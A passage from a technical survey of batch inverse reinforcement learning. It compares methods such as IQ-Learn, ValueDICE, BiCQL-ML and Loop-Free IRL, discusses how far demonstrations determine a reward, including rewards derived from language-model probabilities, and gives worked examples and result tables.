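where $V^\pi$ is the policy's soft value, including its entropy bonus. The learner can therefore train a Q-function on the demonstrations and calculate the reward afterwards. With a few discrete actions, the soft-optimal policy follows directly from the Q-function. With continuous actions, the learner usually trains a policy network as well.

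ValueDICE compares the learner's distribution of states and actions with the expert's by estimating the ratio between them. This avoids a separate reinforcement learning procedure, but the learner still trains a policy. According to *BiCQL-ML*, the estimated ratio becomes unreliable for states and actions far from the data.

Offline ML-IRL and CLARE both learn a transition model, so neither is model-free. Offline ML-IRL fits its model to the log and penalises state-action pairs where the model is uncertain. It then alternates between improving a policy inside the model and changing the reward to make the expert's actions more likely. CLARE combines its model with a cautious reward and also trains a policy while learning the reward.

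BiCQL-ML drops the policy but alternates between a reward and a Q-function. It first fits $Q$ to the current reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, with an added penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

It then fits the reward to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ and repeats. If the Q-function satisfied the soft Bellman equation exactly, the second step would return the reward it started with. So, apart from fitting errors, only the penalty can add new information. The expression in brackets is $-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_Q$ is the soft-optimal policy for $Q$, so the penalty is the behavioural cloning loss. The penalty applies to every logged action, including any taken by a less expert policy.

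With a single demonstration, a policy trained on BiCQL-ML's reward did better than cloning and ValueDICE on three of four simulated walking and running tasks, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the fourth. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE came close to that policy on several tasks. As with CR-IRL, part of the lead over cloning may come from the new policy's extra training in the simulator.

| Method | Can train from stored data | Transition model | What it still trains in alternation |
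|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Yes | None | Q-function and, with continuous actions, a policy |
| ValueDICE | Yes | None | Density ratio and policy |
| Offline ML-IRL | Yes | Learned | Reward and policy |
| CLARE | Yes | Learned | Reward and policy |
| BiCQL-ML | Yes | None | Reward and Q-function |
| Loop-Free IRL | Yes | None | Nothing |

### Reading a Q-function from a diffusion policy

Loop-Free IRL, which Yang Chen and colleagues present in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, follows a fixed sequence of training steps, each of which uses the frozen results of earlier steps, so it never alternates between a reward and a policy. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal relative to a reference policy $\mu$, which describes how the expert would act if all rewards were equal:

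$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the temperature. A uniform $\mu$ gives the usual soft-optimal expert. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \nabla_a \log \mu(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The value $V(s)$ does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the derivative with respect to the action. The derivative of the expert's log-probability therefore determines the derivative of the Q-function.

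A diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into an action in many small steps, supplies that gradient. During training, the learner adds known amounts of noise to the expert's recorded actions, and the network learns to predict the noise. Dividing the predicted noise by the standard deviation of the added noise and reversing the sign gives an estimate of $\nabla_a \log \pi_E$, which points towards actions the expert is more likely to take. The network doesn't need to learn a normalised density, because the normalising constant also disappears from the gradient.

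Take the one-step controller again. Suppose that from $s = 1$ its corrections follow a bell curve centred on −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradient of the log-density is then $-100(a + 0.8)$. At $a = -0.7$ it is −10, which points back towards −0.8. With a uniform reference policy and a temperature of 1, the Q-function must be

$$Q(1,a) = -50(a+0.8)^2 + b,$$

where $b$ is an unknown constant. A correction of −0.7 is therefore worse than one of −0.8 by 0.5.

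The estimate is good only when the added noise is small. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would roughly double the variance of the controller's actions and halve the gradient. In a small maze, Chen and colleagues found that four times the usual noise cut the success rate from 0.98 to 0.87, and eight times the usual noise cut it to 0.68.

The learner also requires each recorded action to have a Q-value at least 1 higher than slightly altered versions of it. This "value anchoring" can conflict with the gradient. In the controller example, a recorded correction of −0.7 is 0.375 worse than −0.75, but anchoring pushes the network to score it at least 1 higher. In the small maze, changing the anchoring margin to 0.5 lowered the success rate from 0.98 to 0.57, and changing it to 2 lowered the rate to 0.61. Someone with only a log would have no success rates to guide the choice of margin.

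Next, the learner needs the soft value of each state. Instead of computing an integral, it looks for the number $V(s)$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big] = 1.$$

A value network meets this condition by minimising the average of $e^z - z - 1$, where $z = (Q - V)/\varepsilon$. The Q-network stays fixed, so this step is another regression.

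### The offset that action gradients cannot show

The constant $b$ in the controller's Q-function can be different in every state. Adding $b(s)$ to $Q(s,a)$ changes the value of every action in that state equally and leaves the gradient with respect to the action unchanged. The expert's choice of action therefore shows which actions are better in a given state, but not whether the state itself is good.

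The offset still affects the reward. It raises the state's soft value by the same amount, so the Bellman equation gives

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\, b(s').$$

This is potential-based shaping again, so every bounded offset explains the expert's behaviour equally well.

Chen and colleagues choose an offset by minimising the squared reward over the stored transitions, plus a small penalty on $b(s)^2$. They also set the Q-value to zero in absorbing states, where the episode has ended and no more reward is available. The minimisation assumes that the true reward is small on the transitions in the data. Chen and colleagues describe it as enforcing consistency with the environment's transitions, but the reward is unknown, and any offset is consistent with some reward. RCAL, the classification method of Piot and colleagues, relies on a similar preference for small rewards.

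The answer then depends on which transitions the data contain. Suppose the docking robot is soft-optimal and gives the right command 90% of the time. The table shows the smallest rewards that fit this behaviour, leaving out the extra penalty. One column uses a log in which all four combinations of place and command are equally common, and the other uses the robot's own log, with later steps discounted.

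| State | Command | Reward from a balanced log | Reward from the robot's own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Switch | 0.06 | −0.49 |
| Away | Stay | −1.15 | −1.98 |
| Docked | Stay | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Docked | Switch | −0.06 | −1.19 |

If the true reward is for being docked, the reward recovered from the balanced log has a correlation of 0.67 with it over the four combinations, and the reward recovered from the robot's own log has a correlation of 0.47. Both recovered rewards predict exactly the same behaviour.

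After fixing the offset, the learner refits the value network and trains a reward network on $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for the stored transitions. It clips extreme values and rescales the rest to keep training stable.

### Training time and agreement with the true reward

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three mazes of increasing size, a robot arm with four kitchen tasks, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared it with eight other methods over five runs each. The other methods included DIFO and DRAIL, which use diffusion models inside an adversarial loop like GAIL's, and the online form of maximum-likelihood IRL.

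The table gives training hours for three of the tasks and average correlations with the true reward for all six. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of rewards follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings. The hours for Loop-Free IRL include training the diffusion policy.

| Method | Large maze | Kitchen | Pen | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
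| Loop-Free IRL | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Online ML-IRL | 13.33 | 18.42 | 18.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | 7.73 | 7.40 | 10.83 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 6.88 | 9.55 | 4.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | 5.17 | 5.91 | 4.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DRAIL | 3.05 | 3.33 | 7.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 6.67 | 7.80 | 3.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 10.88 | 13.72 | 14.88 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 5.52 | 6.83 | 6.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

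Loop-Free IRL was the fastest method on all six tasks. It was 1.7 times as fast as the next fastest method in the large maze and 3.2 times as fast in the small one, with the other tasks in between. The reported hours appear to cover only recovering the reward. A user who wants a policy then has to train one, whereas AIRL, for example, already has a policy when it finishes.

The method also had the highest Pearson correlation on five tasks and the highest Spearman correlation on five. A Pearson correlation of 0.77 means that a straight-line rescaling of the recovered reward accounts for about 59% of the variation in the true one. As the docking example shows, this measure depends on whether the assumption behind the offset holds, as well as on the fit to the expert. The good results suggest that assuming small rewards is reasonable in these tasks, but it may not be elsewhere.

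A high correlation did not guarantee that a policy trained on the recovered reward would reach the goal. The method's highest Pearson correlation, 0.84, was in the large maze, but the policy there reached the goal in only 31% of attempts, compared with 39% in the medium maze and 98% in the small one. A reward can rank most steps correctly and still be wrong at the few junctions that determine whether the agent reaches the goal.

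Removing the offset lowered performance on the maze, kitchen, pen and Push-T tasks. Using half and then a quarter of the demonstrations also lowered performance, which Chen and colleagues attribute to having fewer expert actions to anchor the Q-function. The full sets contained 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for the pen and Push-T, and 19 for the kitchen.

### Whether expert recordings are enough

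Chen and colleagues call the method fully offline because training needs no new interaction with the environment. But the learner uses two stored datasets to estimate the offset and train the final reward: the expert's demonstrations, and trajectories collected by running the reference policy.

The method is batch and model-free by the definitions used here, but it needs the second dataset because expert demonstrations do not show where other actions lead. Collecting that dataset with a uniform reference policy means letting an agent act at random, which is harmless in a simulated maze but unacceptable with patients.

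An existing log of ordinary behaviour might replace the random trajectories. This would require knowing the policy $\mu$ that produced the log well enough to compute $\nabla_a \log \mu$, and treating $\mu$ as the baseline for interpreting the expert, which is a strong assumption. If $\mu$ were the expert's own policy, the two gradients would cancel and the recovered reward would not favour any action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

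They compared a uniform reference policy with a bell-shaped one taken from a separate, frozen network. These are the average returns on three simulated movement tasks:

| Task | Uniform reference | Bell-shaped reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

Neither choice was best throughout, so a user would need some other reason to prefer one.

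### Rewards from a language model's own probabilities

In text generation, a learner can work out the result of any action, even one that no expert took. A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is".

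Strictly, this setting has a known model of the environment, so it is not model-free, but the model is exact and using it takes no extra compute. It stops being exact when the next state includes a user's reply or the result of a web search.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use this to calculate a reward from a trained language model without further training. The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by the same exponential formula that describes a soft-optimal expert. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values. Without discounting, the reward for token $a$ after text $s$ is

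$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\hat\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model, $\alpha$ the temperature and $V$ the soft value calculated from the logits. When the learner adds up the rewards over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

*LC-ERD* (2026) treats the logits and the soft Q-function as identical, but next-token training does not determine the offset here either, because adding the same number to every logit after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5. With a temperature of 1, the two log-probabilities add up to −0.80. Raising all the logits after "is" by 3 lowers the reward for "is" by 3 and raises the reward for "blue" by 3. The total reward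 for the response stays the same, so a learner can compare whole responses to one prompt, but the rewards for single tokens are partly arbitrary.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the total on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses in which one is better, so guessing would score 50%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the language model, the method chose the better response 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best specially trained reward model in the comparison (70.1%). Asking the same language model to judge the responses directly gave at most 64.6%. The method's accuracy varied widely by subject, with 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. The language model was already instruction-tuned, so the test does not show what pre-training alone provides.

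They then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The trained model's average score on five mathematics tests was 38.8, up from 33.0 before training. Their theory predicts an improvement because mistakes compound less when a learner optimises a reward than when it copies tokens. It also predicts that repeating the process with the improved model brings no further gain.

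The theory assumes that the training text comes from a near-optimal expert, but much text on the web does not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this assumption alongside deterministic transitions. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could strengthen biases it has already learned.

Common phrases also get high rewards just for being common. Human writers vary their words, and a soft-optimal model accounts for this variation with an entropy bonus. If a learner maximises log-probability without that bonus, the best policy always gives the most probable response. Shorter responses also tend to have a higher total log-probability, because every log-probability in the sum is zero or negative.

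Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, deal with the preference for short responses by subtracting a baseline. They show that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce expert responses, has the same objective as a special case of IQ-Learn with no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. They then reward each token by how much more probable it became in the second half of that training:

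$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s).$$

In one example, the researchers changed a correct overtime pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed.

They fine-tuned four pre-trained models on 100,000 expert responses and then trained each one further on its recovered reward. GPT-4o compared the models' responses before and after this further training on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The figures are the percentages of comparisons won after the further training, so 50 means no improvement.

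| Model | With the baseline | With the value terms put back | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Log-probability alone brought essentially no improvement. Including the value terms, which belong in the reward under the Bellman equation, also gave worse results than omitting them. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimated values. The arbitrary offset in the logits may be one source of it.

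In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the preference for common phrases in open-ended writing. Their reward keeps the log-probability but adds a bonus for tokens that became more likely when the model was fine-tuned on good writing. The bonus shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1, so predictable tokens get little of it. They compared the two rewards on several writing tests, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using other language models to score the results.

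| Test | Fine-tuned only | Log-probability reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Open-ended questions | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Story continuation and similar tasks | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |

Log-probability helped on two of these tests, unlike in the experiments of Li, Vu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues averaged the reward over the length of each response, which removes most of the advantage of stopping early. The correction mattered less in mathematics, where a common answer is more often correct. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 44.1 on six tests. Training on log-probability raised the average to 48.9, and training with the correction raised it to 50.2.

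## How far do demonstrations determine the reward when no reward class is assumed?

The methods described so far all restrict the search or add a rule for picking one reward. GIRL considers only weighted sums of listed features, CR-IRL limits the policies the expert could have followed, and GenPQR imposes a normalisation. These restrictions do much to determine the reward. If the docking robot's reward can depend only on where the robot is, its behaviour implies that being docked is at least as good as being away, and little else remains to be determined. Without that restriction, the reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of place and command. If all four are drawn at random from the same bell curve, about a third of the draws make the robot's policy optimal.

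### The feasible reward set

A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains every such reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for this set. In the discounted notation used here, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - c(s,a),$$

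where $V$ can be any function of state. The penalty $c$ is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Setting $V$ to 9 away and 10 docked, with both penalties at 0.9, gives the robot's original reward of 1 for being docked. Setting $V$ to zero and both penalties to 1 gives the trivial reward that only restates the expert's policy.

A deterministic expert leaves one value free in each state and one penalty free for each action the expert rejects there. This gives $|S||A|$ free numbers, as many as the reward has, so the demonstrations bound the reward with inequalities without determining any part of it.

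Estimating the set takes a lot of data, and most of it has to be about the environment. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who would rather find a treasure than a carrot but recommends a different path because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner who doesn't know how hard the paths are will misread this advice.

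Metelli and colleagues assume a learner that can query any state and action at will and already knows the expert's policy. They ask for two sets that match closely, so that every reward in the estimated set is within $\epsilon$ of one in the true set and the other way round. To achieve this with probability $1-\delta$, any method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + |S|\Big)$$

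queries on the hardest problems, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 on rewards between −1 and 1, and 99% confidence, their bound with its constants comes to about 8.7 million queries. Sampling every state, action and time step equally often is enough to match the bound up to logarithmic factors.

### What a fixed log can establish

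A batch learner cannot make these queries, and if the log leaves out some actions, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no amount of such data determines the feasible set. They propose estimating two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every possible effect of the unrecorded actions, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The feasible set lies between them, and no learner can get tighter limits from the same kind of log.

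The IRLO algorithm estimates both sets from expert demonstrations and a second log of more exploratory behaviour. The number of expert demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because the demonstrations only have to include each state the expert visits. Halving the error takes about four times as many exploratory trajectories. A more cautious version, PIRLO, ensures with high probability that the true set lies between the two estimates, but it needs more data.

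Lazzati and colleagues show that, with only a deterministic expert's log, no reward in the inner set gives more for a rejected action than for the expert's action in the same state. This excludes any reward under which the expert passes up a higher immediate reward for a better long-term return. Suppose the docking robot gets an extra 0.5 for giving the *switch* command on the dock. It should still stay, since leaving would bring 1.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.6 and staying brings 10. But an observer who has never seen *switch* used on the dock has to allow that it might keep the robot there and bring 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5. The reward is therefore possible but not certain. If the log contained enough examples of *switch* on the dock to show that it leads away, the same reward would move into the inner set.

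### What a soft-optimal expert adds

A soft-optimal expert reveals much more about the reward, leaving only the value of each state free. Cao and colleagues note that the policy places $|S|(|A|-1)$ constraints on the reward's $|S||A|$ numbers. For the robot, this leaves two of the four numbers free, however long the log is.

Demonstrations determine the reward even less when it depends on the next state. In a fixed environment, only the reward's average over the possible next states affects behaviour. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both rooms has the same effect as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. If the probabilities change, the two rewards have different averages and can lead to different behaviour.

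A deadline can supply the missing reward values. Suppose the robot is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, earns 1 for each step that begins on the dock, and has two commands left. The last command can't affect its reward, so the robot picks it at random. One step earlier, if the robot is away from the dock, it gives the correct command 71% of the time. The learner can infer from the random last command that the reward doesn't depend on the command, and from the 71% that a step on the dock is worth 1 more than a step away. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a deadline determines the reward up to an added constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows the reward for the final state, and the expert's possible routes are varied enough. The robot meets these conditions with only two steps. However, the method requires that the expert knows when the episode will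 end and that the learner knows the expert knows this.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and gives finite-sample guarantees for estimating it. Even if the estimate is accurate, the chosen reward may not be the expert's.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of these results assume a known rule connecting the reward to the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study three such rules, in which the expert is optimal, soft-optimal, or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their ordinary optimal Q-values. For each rule, they characterise which rewards remain indistinguishable and give necessary and sufficient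 conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from the rule before the inferred reward is wrong. They argue that no behavioural model of people will ever be free of error, so it is useful to know how much error is tolerable.

It is easy to construct cases where the recovered reward bears little relation to the true one. Suppose a faulty radio garbles one robot command in ten, regardless of the situation. Under a soft-optimal model with a temperature of 1, the wrong command is then worse by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, everywhere, so a wrong turn at the top of a staircase is rated exactly as bad as one on an open floor.

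People also discount the future in ways the standard models don't allow. Someone might take £90 today over £100 tomorrow, yet prefer £100 in 31 days to £90 in 30. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence for such reversals. With a constant discount factor, a model that assumes an optimal expert can fit both choices only if the money's value depends on the date.

A good fit does not reveal such errors because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward. One study reviewed by Skalse and Abate found that a wrong assumption about which options the expert had can be catastrophic. CR-IRL's policy class is an assumption of this kind. Another study they review tested models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones can cause large errors in the reward, which shrink as the model improves.

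Learning the behavioural rule and the reward together from the same log still doesn't determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate report a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation. For example, a robot that perfectly maximises a reward for being docked acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises a reward for being away.

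### Comparing policies in the same environment

The ambiguity doesn't matter for comparing policies if the transitions and discount factor stay the same, because all the rewards that explain a soft-optimal expert then rank policies the same way. A hospital that only wants to compare treatment policies for its current patients can therefore use any of these rewards.

This is a strong argument against spending effort on the "true" reward, but it doesn't extend to a deterministic expert. A constant reward is then feasible, and it can't be used to rank policies. Even feasible rewards that make the expert strictly best can rank other policies differently. For example, suppose two suboptimal robots both start away from the dock. One never moves, and the other switches at every step. Under the original reward they earn 0 and 4.7, so the switching robot is better. Under a feasible reward with $V$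 set to zero, a penalty of 0.1 for staying away and a penalty of 5 for leaving the dock, the first robot loses 1 and the second loses 23.7. Both rewards make the expert's policy the best, so either would do for reproducing the expert, but they rank the other two robots in opposite orders.

### Do advantage rewards transfer?

Once the environment changes, the choice of reward within the set matters even for finding the best policy. "Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CR-IRL) considers advantages more transferable than Q-functions, and a simple example gives some support for this. Suppose a robot is one step from its dock, and arriving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-function is 1 for going forward and 0.9 for waiting a step. A learner given these values as rewards would wait forever, for a discounted return of 9. The advantages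 are 0 and −0.1, so a learner given those as rewards would dock at once, whatever its discount factor.

Changing what the actions do is a harder test. Suppose *left* reaches a goal that gives a reward of 1, *right* misses it, and the episode ends after either action. The Q-function is 1 for *left* and 0 for *right*, and the advantages are 0 and −1. Now suppose the two actions swap effects.

| Reward given to the learner | Best action before the swap | Best action after the swap |
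|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | Left | Right |
| Q-function | Left | Left |
| Advantage | Left | Left |

The advantage reward does no better here than the Q-function. An optimal expert's advantages are 0 for its own actions and never positive for the others. No policy can therefore collect more than 0 in total, and the expert's old policy always collects 0, so it is optimal under this reward in every environment with the same states and actions. An advantage reward transfers well when that policy would still be good, for instance if the robot starts somewhere new, but it is no more useful than a cloned policy when the change requires different behaviour.

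The learner could avoid this by attaching the reward to the outcome of the action. But going left and reaching the goal always happen together in the original log, so the log contains no evidence for attaching the reward to one rather than the other.

### State-only rewards

The state-only version of AIRL resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, so it can't reward going left in itself. If that assumption is true and the expert is soft-optimal, the behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant. For the docking robot, this selects the reward for being docked, which still worked after the technician crossed the wires.

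Van der Laan and colleagues list state-only rewards and deterministic transitions among the strong conditions that AIRL requires. The expert's choices must also connect all the states, because behaviour under a state-only reward only allows comparisons between states that the expert could have reached in one step from the same state. For example, if every action on the ground floor of a building leads upstairs and every action upstairs leads back down, the expert never chooses between the two floors, so adding a reward for being upstairs would not change the expert's behaviour.

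Demonstrations can contradict the state-only assumption, but not a normalisation. The assumption requires the robot to prefer the right command equally strongly in both places, because in both it is choosing between ending up docked and ending up away. If a soft-optimal robot gives the right command 90% of the time when away and 99% when docked, no state-only reward fits its behaviour. Its reward may include a penalty for switching, for example.

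Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also make the feasible set sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues prove that without restrictions, a small error changes the set only slightly, but they show with an example that this can fail for state-only rewards. An expert chooses an action that leads to one state with probability just above a half and otherwise to a second state, while the alternative action leads to each with equal probability. The first state must then be worth at least as much as the second. If the learner's estimate falls just below a half, it will conclude that the second must be worth at least as much as the first, however small the error. A batch learner estimating transitions from a short log could easily make such an error. If a method also requires a minimum gap between the expert's action and the rest, as some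 do, a small error may leave no feasible reward at all.

### Watching the expert in several environments

A second environment can supply information missing from the first. Suppose an observer has logs of the soft-optimal robot from before and after the technician crossed its wires. If the robot were rewarded for giving the commands that were right before the change, then when it started away from the dock it would keep issuing *switch*, which now does nothing. If the second log shows it issuing *stay* and driving to the dock, the observer can rule out that reward. For this robot, solving the equations shows that the two logs together determine the reward up to an added constant.

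Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an expert's policies in two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the expert has the same reward in both and the environments' transitions or discount factors differ enough. They differ enough if no change to the state values, apart from adding constants, has the same effect on the reward in both environments. When the environments only just meet this condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

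*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose where to watch the expert. The learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then keeps choosing the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In a new environment, there may be a further error that more demonstrations don't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

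They tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method was given 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from just one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The figures are the worst shortfall in return, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten environments differed to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

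| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
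| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments varied evenly, nearly all the gain came from using several of them, and choosing them carefully added little. When they varied unevenly, the choice mattered a good deal. In both columns, IRL from a single environment transferred worse than plain behavioral cloning. This undercuts the usual claim that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy, at least when the reward comes from one environment.

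In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively achieved with 20 demonstrations what visiting them in turn achieved with 100. The active method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

The method needs new demonstrations from the expert, so it is not a batch method, and it has to solve the forward problem for every environment it uses. It also assumes known reward features and a known temperature, and it was tested only on small simulated problems. Villin and colleagues also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance. A batch learner could use the same idea if the logs cover a change in the environment, such as the same doctors working before and after their hospital buys a faster scanner, but it would have to assume that the doctors'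 aims stayed the same.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set in another way, using different demonstrators in one environment, none of whom has to be optimal. The learner is given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and keeps only the rewards for which every demonstrator is within its limit. Suppose a robot that stays in one place away from the dock is at most 1 short of the best return. If the reward depends only on the state, a step on the dock can then be worth at most 0.11 more than a step away, because the best policy spends the equivalent of nine steps there.

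Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a tight enough limit and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator has tried. They also show that even when all the demonstrators are far from optimal, their combined demonstrations can be used to recover rewards that make the optimal policy best or nearly best, provided their limits are tight and they cover enough different situations.

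The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The figures measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored the shortcut at any given portal and the method treated their behavior as evidence of their preferences. When each new demonstrator knew all the earlier portals plus one more, so that the last demonstrator was optimal, the shortfall of maximum-entropy IRL fell from 0.594 to 0.330, while that of the new method fell from 0.428 to 0.002.

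Kim and colleagues also wrote a neural-network version that trains on stored trajectories, and tested it on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. The recovered model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

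If the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. A limit that is too tight may exclude the true reward.

Adding demonstrators can't remove every ambiguity either. Potential-based shaping leaves every demonstrator's shortfall unchanged, and a constant reward makes every shortfall zero. Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This excludes constant rewards, but in a single environment it can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

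### Using outside knowledge

If no second environment is available, a learner can get the missing number for each state from outside the demonstrations. Van der Laan and colleagues let the learner fix either the reward of a reference action or the value of a reference policy. For example, a hospital may know from past outcomes how well patients in each condition do under standard care. Requiring the recovered reward to give standard care those values determines the missing numbers, as long as the outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

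## What has batch reward recovery shown on records of human behaviour, and how can its rewards be checked?

Records of human behaviour seldom come with a second environment or with known outcomes under a standard policy. The researchers who have done the most with such records studied drivers, Twitter users and the operator of a dam. Instead of relying on either kind of information, they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features and recovered the weights with Σ-GIRL, Ramponi and colleagues' extension of GIRL.

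### Allowing for noisy gradients

GIRL finds the weights that bring the expert's combined policy gradient as close to zero as possible, treating every estimated gradient as equally reliable. In a short log, some estimates are much noisier than others. Σ-GIRL lets the learner adjust the estimates and penalizes adjustments less where the noise is larger.

Let $\hat D$ be the matrix of estimated gradients, with one column per feature and one row per policy parameter. The learner looks for weights $w$ and a corrected matrix $M$ for which the combined gradient is exactly zero:

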